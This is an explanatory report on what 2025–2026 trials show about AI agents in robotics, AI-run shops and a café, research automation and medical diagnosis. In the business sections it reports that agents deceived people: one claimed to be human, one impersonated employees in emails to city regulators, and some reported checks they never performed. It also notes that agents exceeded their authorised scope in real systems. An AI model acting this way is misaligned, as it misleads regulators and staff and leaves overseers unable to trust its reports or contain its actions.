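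The people averaged 95%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model, succeeding in 12 of 30 runs (40%), followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 11 and GPT-5 with nine. In one task, the recipient had moved from the place marked on the map, and the robot had to notice and ask where they were. None of the models did this, though every person did. In another, the robot had to wait until the recipient confirmed taking the butter. Grok 4 instead announced the delivery and returned to its charger six seconds later. Models completed this task in three of 30 runs and people in two of three.

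Google DeepMind's Gemini ER 1.5, a model trained further for reasoning about physical surroundings, succeeded in eight runs, four fewer than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it gives no sign that the extra training helped. Opus 4.1 completed 60% of the runs that required following a long route in short stages, but Sharrock and colleagues attribute this to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line through walls until the robot happened to drift around the corner.

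These models all date from 2025, and newer ones navigate much better, at least in simulation. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot, 2026) reports that Astra followed route instructions in 92% of 50 episodes and found a requested object in 82% of another 50. It beat the specialised navigation models in the same tests, although it took long detours when searching. Nobody in these simulations moves to another room or has to confirm a delivery, so the results don't show whether newer models would still fail Butter-Bench's social tasks.

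Planning is also harder when the agent has to discover how objects behave. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* (2026) reports that agents using some of the strongest models available in March 2026 struggled with BuilderBench tasks that required exploration. The researchers suspect that poor exploration is the main bottleneck.

### A hundred household tasks

The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) tests the whole robot, though only in simulation. A two-armed robot on wheels must complete 100 household tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, and entrants can train on 200 human demonstrations of each task. A run fails if it takes more than 1.5 times as long as the average demonstration. The organisers rank entries by Q-score, the share of a task's goal conditions that the robot satisfies, and also report how many runs satisfy all the conditions.

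The winning entry in 2025, from the Robot Learning Collective, fully completed 12.4% of runs. The second-placed entry in 2026, described in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), fully completed 41.2%. Both results come from the organisers' hidden test. The 2026 entry's Q-score of 0.615 implies that its unsuccessful runs met about 35% of their goal conditions on average.

The tasks changed between the two years, so an easier mix could explain part of the increase. Larchenko and colleagues, who had also built the 2025 winner, compared results on the 50 tasks that both years share. Their VLA's Q-score on these tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371, even though the 2026 rules allowed a quarter less time. They had trained it for longer and on more tasks, and had fixed several bugs, so they can't say how much each change contributed.

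He and colleagues used a world action model, which predicts upcoming video frames and the robot's movements. They added a separate program that estimates how far the task has progressed, which helps because some situations look alike at different stages. For example, a closed microwave looks much the same before and after the popcorn goes in.

| System | Fully completed | Q-score | Test |
|---|---:|---:|---|
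| Robot Learning Collective, 2025 winner | 12.4% | 0.260 | 50 tasks, hidden test by the organisers |
| He and colleagues, 2026 second place | 41.2% | 0.615 | 100 tasks, hidden test by the organisers |
| AutoLab, VLA with guided corrections | 45.4% | 0.641 | 100 tasks, public test by the developers |
| Larchenko and colleagues, 2026 ninth place | 27.3% | 0.446 | 100 tasks, public test by the developers |
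| GPT-6 Astra, run by SenseNova | 37% | – | 100 tasks, one run each |

He and colleagues report the Astra result in the last row. With one run per task, the result is compatible with a true success rate of roughly 28% to 47%, so Astra may be as good overall as the best specialised systems or clearly worse. It certainly uses more time and computation, averaging more than 400 minutes and 70 million tokens per task for preparation and execution.

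The two designs differ more on individual tasks. Larchenko and colleagues gave 14 tasks to Astra, which reached a Q-score of 0.639, compared with 0.108 for their VLA. On installing smoke detectors, the scores were 1.0 and 0.10. The gap across the 14 tasks is exaggerated because of how the team chose them from 27. For each one, either the VLA was weak and Astra had done better in trials, or the VLA scored so close to zero that there was little to lose by using Astra. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) compared a system that combines an LLM with learned skills against π0.5 from identical starting positions. On the microwave popcorn task, the combined system succeeded in eight of 20 runs and π0.5 in two. Across five tasks, the combined system succeeded in 37 of 100 runs and π0.5 in seven.

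An LLM's ability to help a VLA by correcting it during a run may depend on how the corrections reach the motors. AutoLab's VLA completed 40.6% of runs alone and 45.4% with guidance from a larger model. Larchenko and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol monitor their VLA and call in Astra when the VLA got stuck, but found no gain they could attribute to the interventions. AutoLab had trained an extra component to turn corrections into different movements, whereas Larchenko and colleagues returned control to an unchanged VLA that still could not perform the precise step. This may explain the different results, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same VLA.

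### Moved objects and changed wording

A robot can score well on a test by repeating movements that suit one arrangement of objects. Many models score close to 100% on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, so it no longer shows which of them are better. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) therefore changes one aspect of each task at a time: the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instructions, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the layout of the objects.

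OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model released in 2025, succeeded in 93% of runs with a new background, 80% with new wording and 74% with a new layout. Its success rate fell to 56% when the camera moved and to 32% when the arm started in a different pose. Later models have had higher success rates. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reported that π0.5 averaged 84.6% over all the changes. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reported that a world action model succeeded in 96.2% of runs with changed starting poses and 91.2% with changed wording, compared with 98.2% on the original tasks. New camera angles and large rearrangements of objects remained difficult.

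High scores on reworded instructions are weaker evidence that a model understands the instructions than they seem, because the task stays the same. A model could ignore the words, recognise the task from the scene and still score just as well. A stricter test would keep the scene and change the task.

A leading system can still fail a task completely when the layout changes. In 2025 Larchenko and colleagues' model had a Q-score of 0.757 on cooking bacon, but in 2026 its successor scored zero. In seven of the ten test runs, the bacon tray was on a fridge shelf about 41 centimetres lower than in every demonstration. The other three runs also failed, so the shelf is probably only part of the explanation.

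LLMs depend on familiar examples too. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports near-perfect results for Astra on several LIBERO variants, including LIBERO-PRO, which alters the original tasks. Before the tests, Astra studied the available training demonstrations or practised, and wrote itself notes and small programs. This preparation helped less the more the test tasks differed from what it had studied.

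### Real robots

Developers of robot models usually choose the tasks, train the competing systems and judge the results themselves. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) describes a more independent comparison. Evaluators at seven universities and research institutes ran pairs of models on the same type of robot arm, without knowing which was which, and recorded which did better. They chose their own tasks and surroundings, which makes it hard to tune a model for the test. After more than 600 runs with seven models, Atreya and colleagues concluded that this method ranks models more accurately than a conventional test at a single site. The method only compares models with each other, so the top model may still fail at many household tasks.

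AutoLab's own tests on real robots show large gains. On 12 tabletop tasks with 20 trials each, its VLA succeeded 57.9% of the time, compared with 26.7% for π0.5. The robot also made pour-over coffee, which took about four minutes and required handling a paper filter. After a failure at one filter step, the VLA recovered in 14 of 100 trials when it retried unaided and in 94 with a component trained for recovery. At another step, the figures were 8 and 82. Recovery can evidently improve a great deal when developers know where failures occur, but the developers trained the component for these particular steps, so the result does not show that the robot would recover from unfamiliar mistakes.

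Galbot's tests of Astra and π0.5 are more independent, since Galbot developed neither model. Galbot ran them in simulation. On ten single-arm tasks, mostly moving named objects to a given place, Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 trials and π0.5 in 18. Neither model had been trained on examples of these tasks. π0.5, which Physical Intelligence developed, is a popular foundation for robot systems, but it fails at many simple requests without further training.

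Astra showed more weaknesses when it directed physical robots. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* covers eight robot set-ups, from single arms to a humanoid. Astra did well at picking things up from a table and could reposition a camera to get a better view, but it had trouble with soft materials, precise contact and long tasks.

An LLM can also help with robots by writing their software. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight researchers with no robotics expertise split into two teams and tried to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with access to Claude took about half as long on average, and only that team made substantial progress towards autonomous fetching. Because each condition had only one team, some of the difference could be due to the people.

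In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. The model took under 10 minutes on the four tasks that both human teams had finished, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it. A year earlier, Claude Opus 4.1 had failed to connect to the robot on its own.

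The tasks that became much faster were software tasks, such as reading the camera and detecting the ball. Opus 4.7 could move the robot dog behind the ball but could not control the push well enough to bring the ball back. People using a hand controller had managed this after some practice, by watching where the ball went and adjusting the next push. An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that made the dog fetch the ball, so the dog itself was capable of the task.

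### Which part of the robot is at fault

In Butter-Bench, people scored 95% and models scored 40% with the same robot and tools, so the gap is mainly due to the models. In BEHAVIOR, people completed every task by operating the simulated robot remotely, so its arms and grippers are adequate for the tasks. However, the operators may have had a better view than the robot's cameras provide.

Galbot compared two ways of using Astra to control a robot, in 50 paired trials on ten two-armed tasks. Astra succeeded in 26% of trials when it specified every movement and in 48% when it reviewed and corrected movements proposed by π0.5, a vision-language-action model. π0.5 supplied 86% of the steps in the second setup. Adding it raised partial-credit scores from 40 to 100 on folding clothes and from 12 to 64 on building a tower. Precise control was therefore the main obstacle on these tasks. On sorting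 objects, however, Astra scored 100 alone and 71 with π0.5, which suggests that π0.5's proposals hindered Astra when the challenge was to decide where things belonged.

Some failures come from the language model even when the robot's control is good. In one of Galbot's trials, Astra reported that an egg was standing upright when it was lying on its side. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found that the model often failed to identify which condition of a task was still unmet and lost track of changes it had made earlier, such as leaving a refrigerator open. Cameras show only part of a room, so the model has to remember what is out of sight.

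Other failures come from missing sensors or poor tools. Without a force sensor, even a better language model has no force measurements to use. Larchenko and colleagues found that rebuilding Astra's tools mattered more than rewording its prompts. For example, the robot fell over during long drives until they limited its speed.

Robot training data is scarce for VLAs and LLMs alike. BEHAVIOR's 20,000 demonstrations took 1,950 hours of remote operation and cover only 100 tasks in one simulator. A company that wants comparable data for its own kitchen or warehouse has to pay people to operate a real robot there. Text is far more plentiful because people write it for other purposes. Simulated practice is cheaper, but it helps only if friction, lighting and soft materials behave much as they do in reality.

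### Delay and damage

Most of Astra's high scores depend on a simulator that pauses while the model computes. In one of Galbot's tests, a 30-second walk required 250 calls to the model, averaging almost 40 seconds each, for a total of more than two and a half hours. BEHAVIOR Challenge rules allow an average of one second of computing for every thirtieth of a second in the simulated house, so a system can qualify even if it runs 30 times too slowly for a real one. Larchenko and colleagues' Astra agent ran about 17 times slower than real time and cost tens of dollars per episode.

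System design can limit the effects of the language model's delay. A fast controller can keep a humanoid balanced while the LLM works out what to do next, but it does not help when the decision itself is urgent, as when a pan starts to boil over. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tests this problem with a prototype benchmark in which the simulated world keeps moving during the model's calls. Astra's observations were sometimes out of date by the time it acted.

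Simulators also make it easier to retry after a mistake. When the same researchers allowed up to ten times the normal number of steps, Astra's success on RoboDojo, a set of two-armed tasks, roughly tripled to 81.9%, because it could keep trying. They could not extend attempts on real robots because of safety, mechanical limits and the need to finish in reasonable time. Larchenko and colleagues' agent also learned its tasks with the help of retries, saving the simulated scene before a difficult step and restoring it after a failure. A real robot has to clean up spilled popcorn before it can try again, and it cannot retry with a glass it has broken.

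The robot in Butter-Bench came close to this kind of damage through two separate faults. Some models did not account for the robot's wheels and headed for the stairs. Telling them about the wheels solved that, but Sharrock and colleagues doubt that developers could list every such limit for a more complex robot. In another case, a model recognised the danger but drove closer to photograph the stairs for a warning, and the robot went over the edge because the model's control was too imprecise.

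## Agents running real businesses and workflows

Andon Labs, the company behind the Butter-Bench robot test, has also put agents in charge of real businesses. Instead of using robots, these agents hire people for the physical work and direct them by chat. The agents must keep track of rules, orders and promises for months, while employees, suppliers, customers and officials make competing demands.

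### Project Vend

The first of these businesses was a small vending machine in Anthropic's office. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the machine, named the agent Claudius and told it to make a profit. Willison's *Project Vend* describes the set-up. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The companies told it how much stock the machine could hold and instructed it not to order far more than that. Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

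Claudius lost money at first. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Anthropic's employees goaded it into steep discounts, and it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. The discounts were a simple multi-party failure in which the customers wanted low prices, the owner wanted a profit, and the agent gave in to the people it was talking to.

For the next phase, Anthropic used newer Claude models and gave the agent better tools, including records of its customers and stock. The agent also had to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer, and a second agent acted as its chief executive. According to TechFeed, profitability improved, but the agent remained easy to manipulate and still made legally doubtful decisions. Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures together, so the trial doesn't show what effect each had.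 When the two companies put a machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, reporters quickly manipulated that agent too, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines, six language models and more than 500 users. Total sales exceeded $14,000. That figure excludes costs, so it does not show whether the machines made a profit.

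### A shop in San Francisco

In spring 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and a shop called Andon Market, and told it to make a profit. The shop opened on 1 April, according to Pirate Wires. Luna set the prices and opening hours and chose the stock, which included books, candles, prints and games. It also found painters through Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

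Luna also did well at hiring. Its job listings drew more than 100 applications, according to Claw Times, which was relaying other press reports. Luna interviewed about 20 people by video call with its camera off, and disclosed that it was an AI only if someone asked. When one applicant remarked that she could not see the interviewer's face, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

The agent, Luna, had less independence than some descriptions suggest. Moneywise reports that Andon Labs staff still approve significant purchases, although co-founder Lukas Petersson said Luna had full autonomy apart from the lease, which people had to sign. The company also obtained the permits, handles personnel matters, and legally employs the workers on guaranteed pay so that nobody's livelihood depends on the agent's judgement alone.

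Luna describes making dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, in *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website that responds to a reader's request for logs of human and AI decisions. An agent's description of its own work is weak evidence, since several agents in the failed runs discussed earlier reported checks they had never performed. A complete log of who made each decision would show how many Luna made without human input.

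### Leave, lateness and a published salary

Luna struggled with the daily management of people. It forgot to arrange staff for the shop's opening, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*, although Claw Times places the gap on the following day. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays a New York Times report on the first four months, describes several other mistakes:

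- Luna approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left nobody to open the shop.
- It answered 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries". (TechFeed counts these 27 across the San Francisco shop and Andon's café in Stockholm together.)
- It posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel.
- It offered to send an employee an advance through the payment service Venmo, where it had no account.

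Simple software could have prevented some of this. A scheduling program can block leave when nobody else is available, and a harness can withhold salary data from an agent that posts to shared channels. TechFeed also reports that Luna approved a seven-day run of shifts that may have broken California labour law. Andon Labs, the legal employer, would have been liable for any violation.

The salary post shows that an agent can reveal private information in a real workplace. Estimating how often this happens would also require knowing how many private facts Luna handled and how often it could have revealed them.

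Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop each morning, told the New York Times that she had to "boss the boss" more than usual because Luna forgot things. Her work is a hidden form of human review. If she corrects a mistake before it costs money, the shop's results look better than those the agent would have achieved alone.

### How much the shop lost

Published reports disagree on how much the shop lost. Entrepreneur reports a loss of $62,000 after four months. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, citing Time, reports that the bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, a loss of about $39,000. The shop had never made a profit, so it is unlikely to have recovered $23,000 in a month. The $62,000 figure may be the remaining balance misreported as a loss, or it may include costs that Andon Labs paid from another account.

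Even the smaller loss is weak evidence about the agent's performance unless we know which expenses were paid from the account. The lease costs $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months. If the rent came out of Luna's balance, it accounts for nearly the whole loss, and sales roughly covered everything else charged to the account. In April, Luna estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, and rent alone is about half of that.

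In Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, Petersson attributes the losses to Luna's leniency and lack of business intuition. This is plausible, but Andon Labs had no similar shop under a human manager to compare with. A person who opened a boutique with the same rent might also have lost money in the first five months.

### The dismissal

In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. The company called this the first known case of an AI boss firing a person. Excerpts in Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* show that people at the company influenced the outcome at several points.

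Months earlier, Luna had written a staff handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a written warning, and repeated lateness after that to reduced hours or dismissal. Luna then lost track of the policy. When the employee messaged that they would arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that this was no problem and told them not to rush. The employee clocked in at 11:08.

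Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and recommended a documented verbal warning, noting that it had no record of an earlier formal step. The company then told Luna that formal conversations had already taken place. IBTimes UK reports that the company also asked Luna to think more carefully about whether the employee suited the job. Luna then recommended ending the employment, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

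In the terms used earlier, Luna prepared a decision for approval, and it did not raise the question itself. Its recommendation changed after the company gave it new information and asked again, so the result may partly reflect how people asked. In *AI-Informed Dismissal*, Corbeels (2026) argues that this mixture of human and machine decisions exposes gaps in accountability.

The record of earlier warnings is also unclear. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months, which seems inconsistent with Luna's statement that no formal step was on file. The warnings may have been informal, or Luna may have failed to retrieve them. Stan identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Andon Labs identifies it as Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs also said that most models would have done the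 same, but a single dismissal can't test that claim.

Petersson argued that a human manager would have dismissed the employee much sooner. Andon Labs deliberately let the problem continue to see what the agent would do without correction. An ordinary owner would have had no reason to wait, so the months of tolerated lateness are better evidence of how the agent behaves when left alone than of how a business would do with an agent and an attentive owner.

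### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026. Baristas make and serve the coffee, and an agent named Mona manages the rest. Mona first ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The starting budget was $21,000, according to Landymore (2026) in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*.

The agent handled much of the setup competently. It arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, and opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers. Fortune (2026) reports that it also advertised for a barista, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, and that the café passed a Swedish labour inspection. These tasks involve many steps and several outside parties, so they are evidence that current agents can complete such work. Unlike running a café, however, each task has a clear end point, such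 as a granted permit or a signed contract.

PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the agent, Mona, impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. Ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* explains that many official and business dealings in Sweden require BankID, an app that confirms a person's identity. An agent cannot have a BankID, which may be why Mona posed as employees, but it could have asked a human colleague to identify themselves and submit the request. We can't tell how common such deception was without a count of all the emails Mona sent, but even one false email to a regulator may cause trouble for the business and for the employee whose name is on it.

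The agent, Mona, was bad at ordering supplies, buying 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of staff. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, and the baristas pointed out that they would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

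Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed these purchases to old orders dropping out of the agent's context window. This could explain repeated orders, and making the agent check a stock list before buying might prevent them. It doesn't explain the eggs well, because an agent with a perfect record of its orders could still fail to check whether the kitchen had a stove. The tomato purchase looks like bad judgement, since Mona was trying to solve a real problem with fresh tomatoes spoiling.

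### Different mistakes after a change of model

The café took in 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks, roughly half of the $9,000 or so it took in over its first few months, while its agent ran on Gemini. This suggests that many early customers came out of curiosity, and Euronews (2026) describes visitors who went to see what an AI manager was like. A café with an ordinary manager would not have drawn these visitors, so the early sales are a poor guide to what an agent could earn elsewhere.

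Andon Labs says the café paid suppliers about $15,000 over the same months. Ynet reports total spending of about $38,000, more than the original budget and the sales combined. The difference may be wages, rent and equipment, but Ynet gives no breakdown. The café spent far more than it earned by either figure.

Andon Labs then moved Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which focused more on the finances but cut orders too far. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*, a Vietnamese account of a November visit, reports that Mona had stopped ordering pastries and other fresh food over the summer because some of it went unsold. The only food left was a packaged chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Rubel Ali, a barista, said office workers and families came in at lunchtime, found nothing to eat and left.

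A café that stocks enough food for its customers has to throw some away, so reducing waste to zero conflicts with making a profit. The agent bought too much when it ran on Gemini and too little after it switched to GPT-5.5. The newer model probably contributed to the change, but the season, the number of curious visitors and the café's debts also changed. A fairer comparison would give both models the same sales records, ask each for the next week's order, and repeat this over many weeks.

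The latest figures are worse than those from the spring. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported on 12 November that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, running the model cost at least as much as the café earned, so it would not have made a profit even with free coffee and no wages or rent.

Andon Labs chose unusually broad jobs for its agents, and Lukas Petersson told Fortune that simpler operations go better. The company's founders say they want to find out where agents fail, which gives them a reason both to report failures and to choose situations where failure is likely. Their two shops are good evidence that an agent can hire staff, open supplier accounts and then mismanage the stock, but two shops are too few to show how often this would happen. Simulated businesses can be run many times,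 but they leave out real customers and staff.

### How ordinary firms use agents

Most firms give agents much narrower work. For their 2025 study *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build or operate agents and conducted 20 interview-based case studies. They found that 68% of agents in production run for at most ten steps before a human intervenes. The expense claim described earlier took 493 steps. The study also found that 74% of the teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the agents' output.

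A firm may stop an agent after ten steps even if the agent could complete more, because the next action is a payment, an employee has to supply a missing fact, or checking early takes less work than repairing the result. In 2026, agents exceeded their authorised scope in real computer systems on several occasions, which gives firms another reason to keep runs short.

Unlike Andon's trials, the survey covers many organisations, but it relies on what developers chose to report. Because it studies agents in production, firms that abandoned their agents are less likely to appear in it. Its answers also predate the strongest models of 2026. The figure therefore reflects how cautiously firms used agents in 2025, and newer agents may well run longer before anyone steps in.

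### Research tasks and the help they needed

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. It also disclosed that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI's October estimate, given earlier, was a 35% success rate on tasks of this length. If that figure includes assisted successes, and people helped as often as in September, the agents completed fewer than 18% of the tasks unaided. An intervention rate also doesn't measure how much people helped. A researcher who approves access to a dataset contributes much less than one who notices that the whole experiment tests the wrong thing, but each counts as an intervention.

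Outsiders can't inspect these tasks. OpenAI benefits from reporting a high success rate, so its admission that people often had to help is more credible than its claim of success. Neither figure shows whether the agents saved time overall. To find out, someone would have to measure how long people spent giving instructions, stepping in and checking failed attempts.

In their July 2026 study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The papers' original authors served as outside judges and rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome, so the problem is less likely to be specific to one model.

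Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate. If authors accepted half of all such work, they would still reject two projects in a row a quarter of the time. Authors may also prefer the approach they took themselves. Their judgement is still valuable because they know the question well enough to spot an experiment that runs correctly but doesn't answer it. An automatic test that checked only whether the code ran could have passed both projects.

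## What trials with doctors and patients show about medical decisions

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes how AI Consult, a program in which a language model checks clinicians' notes during a visit, helped find a heart defect in a four-month-old boy. He came to a clinic in Nairobi with a fever and a stuffy nose, and Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer who saw him, thought he had a cold. Then a yellow box appeared on her computer with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed the defect. Njeri says she would otherwise have sent the boy home.

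The program flagged one unusual number in the notes. Njeri examined the patient and made the referral, and the specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started the medicines. A full medical decision also includes taking the patient's history, agreeing on a treatment with the patient and checking later whether it worked. Researchers have tested AI on some of these steps far more than on others.

| Step | Evidence discussed below |
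|---|---|
| Taking the history | A chatbot questioned 100 patients in Boston by text. |
| Examining the patient | No AI did this. A clinician supplied the findings, or the AI worked without them. |
| Diagnosing | Researchers have used written cases, the Boston patients and alerts to clinicians in Kenya. |
| Choosing a treatment | Doctors rated plans written by AI, but no AI settled a plan with a patient. |
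| Prescribing | Agents placed orders in test copies of medical records, and an AI system in Utah renews existing prescriptions. |
| Following up | AI wrote follow-up plans, but did not look after patients over time. |

### Written cases

AI does best on written cases, in which a model reads a description of a patient and produces a diagnosis or a plan. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) cites earlier studies in which language models outscored doctors on diagnosis and treatment planning. The paper's benchmark, NOHARM, uses 100 questions that primary care doctors at Stanford Health Care sent to specialists, with details altered to protect the patients. Three doctors rated each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much it would help or harm the patient. A plan loses points for including a harmful action and for leaving out a needed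 one.

The researchers also ran a randomised experiment with 101 generalist doctors in the United States. Each doctor handled two cases with conventional resources only, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. The doctors wrote better plans when they could use AI, but still scored lower than many AI systems working alone.

In cases where the doctors used GPT-5.4, they averaged only 1.8 exchanges, and they often left out good advice it had given them. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than GPT-5.4 did in those conversations, so their plans must have included useful steps that the model missed.

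The scoring may favour the models somewhat. It rewards completeness, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a busy doctor may consider too obvious to write down. The list of possible actions also came from suggestions by eight language models. Doctors checked that each action was plausible, but the list may lack actions that only a doctor would think of.

Wu and colleagues also measured how often following a system's advice could cause severe harm. Across 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering, the rate ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was safer than no care. That comparison matters to a patient who cannot get an appointment, but it is little help in judging whether the system is as safe as a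 doctor.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. A missing test is harder for a reader to notice than a wrong drug, because the reader can check a listed drug against a reference book. The strict grading often counted an action as omitted when the model had implied it without stating it. Even so, *IatroBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in its tests of six models, where leaving out needed advice caused more harm on average than giving bad advice. An Opus model did the scoring and an Opus model did best on omissions, so the ranking of the models is less reliable than the overall pattern.

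Models also give some unsafe answers to patients' own questions. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues that put 222 such questions to versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3. Between 5% and 13% of the responses were unsafe, depending on the model. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

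### What a written case leaves out

If a written case describes a four-month-old boy with a fever, a stuffy nose and a heart murmur, most models would probably recommend a heart specialist. But the hard part of the visit was deciding to listen to his heart, and a model that is told about the murmur doesn't have to make that decision.

A weakness of every written case is that somebody has already chosen the facts. In NOHARM, a primary care doctor had met the patient, decided what was relevant and asked a specialist a question. Reviewers then amended the recommendations or added missing details in 61% of the cases. A patient at home may not know which symptom matters and may never mention it.

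The way someone describes the facts also affects the models' answers. Wu and colleagues made ten variants of each case by changing details that specialists agreed should not affect the advice, for example by adding a past illness. Every model scored worse on the variants.

In tests with simulated patients, models can diagnose much less accurately when they have to gather the facts themselves. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) cites AgentClinic, a 2024 benchmark in which a model has to question the patient instead of reading a finished case. Diagnostic accuracy could fall to a tenth of its level on the written version. Newer models probably ask better questions, but the difficulty remains. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) tested models that had to interpret a doctor's vague requests, search a medical record and talk to a patient who gave ambiguous answers.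 It concludes that even the strongest models are far from reliable in this role, and that interaction and coordination are major obstacles.

### A diagnostic chatbot with real patients

Researchers have tested Google's diagnostic chatbot, AMIE, with actors and with patients. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a randomised comparison with 20 primary care doctors, in which AMIE performed strongly across 159 scenarios. Trained actors played the patients, so the results may not carry over to ordinary care.

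*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tested AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. Before an urgent care appointment, 100 adults described their problem to AMIE in a text chat. AMIE asked questions, summarised the answers so that the patient could correct them, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with a doctor. Each patient saw a doctor up to five days later, and the doctor received the transcript and a summary. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 conversations and then on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash.

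Eight weeks after each appointment, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions read the patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. For 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments (90%), AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis or something very close to it. The first diagnosis on the list was right for 55 patients (56%).

Another group of doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the clinic's doctors, without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but they rated the clinic doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

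The clinic's doctors could examine the patient and order tests, while AMIE knew only what the patient had typed. The doctors could also read AMIE's suggestions, so their results don't show how well doctors do alone. AMIE may also have influenced the final diagnoses used to judge it. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, and it often rested on the judgement of a doctor who might have read AMIE's list. AMIE tended to be more accurate for these patients than for the 46 whose diagnosis a test had confirmed. This could be because their illnesses were simpler or because AMIE influenced their final diagnoses.

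A doctor watched every conversation by video and could stop it if the patient was distressed or at risk. None of the 100 conversations had to be stopped, though the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. The supervising doctors did interject to speak to three patients, in one case because AMIE had described a past operation as a future one.

The study also left out many of the hardest patients. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. Two people had to leave partway through because they turned out to want help with one of these, although their appointments were for something else. A written case based on the stated reason for either appointment would have described the wrong problem.

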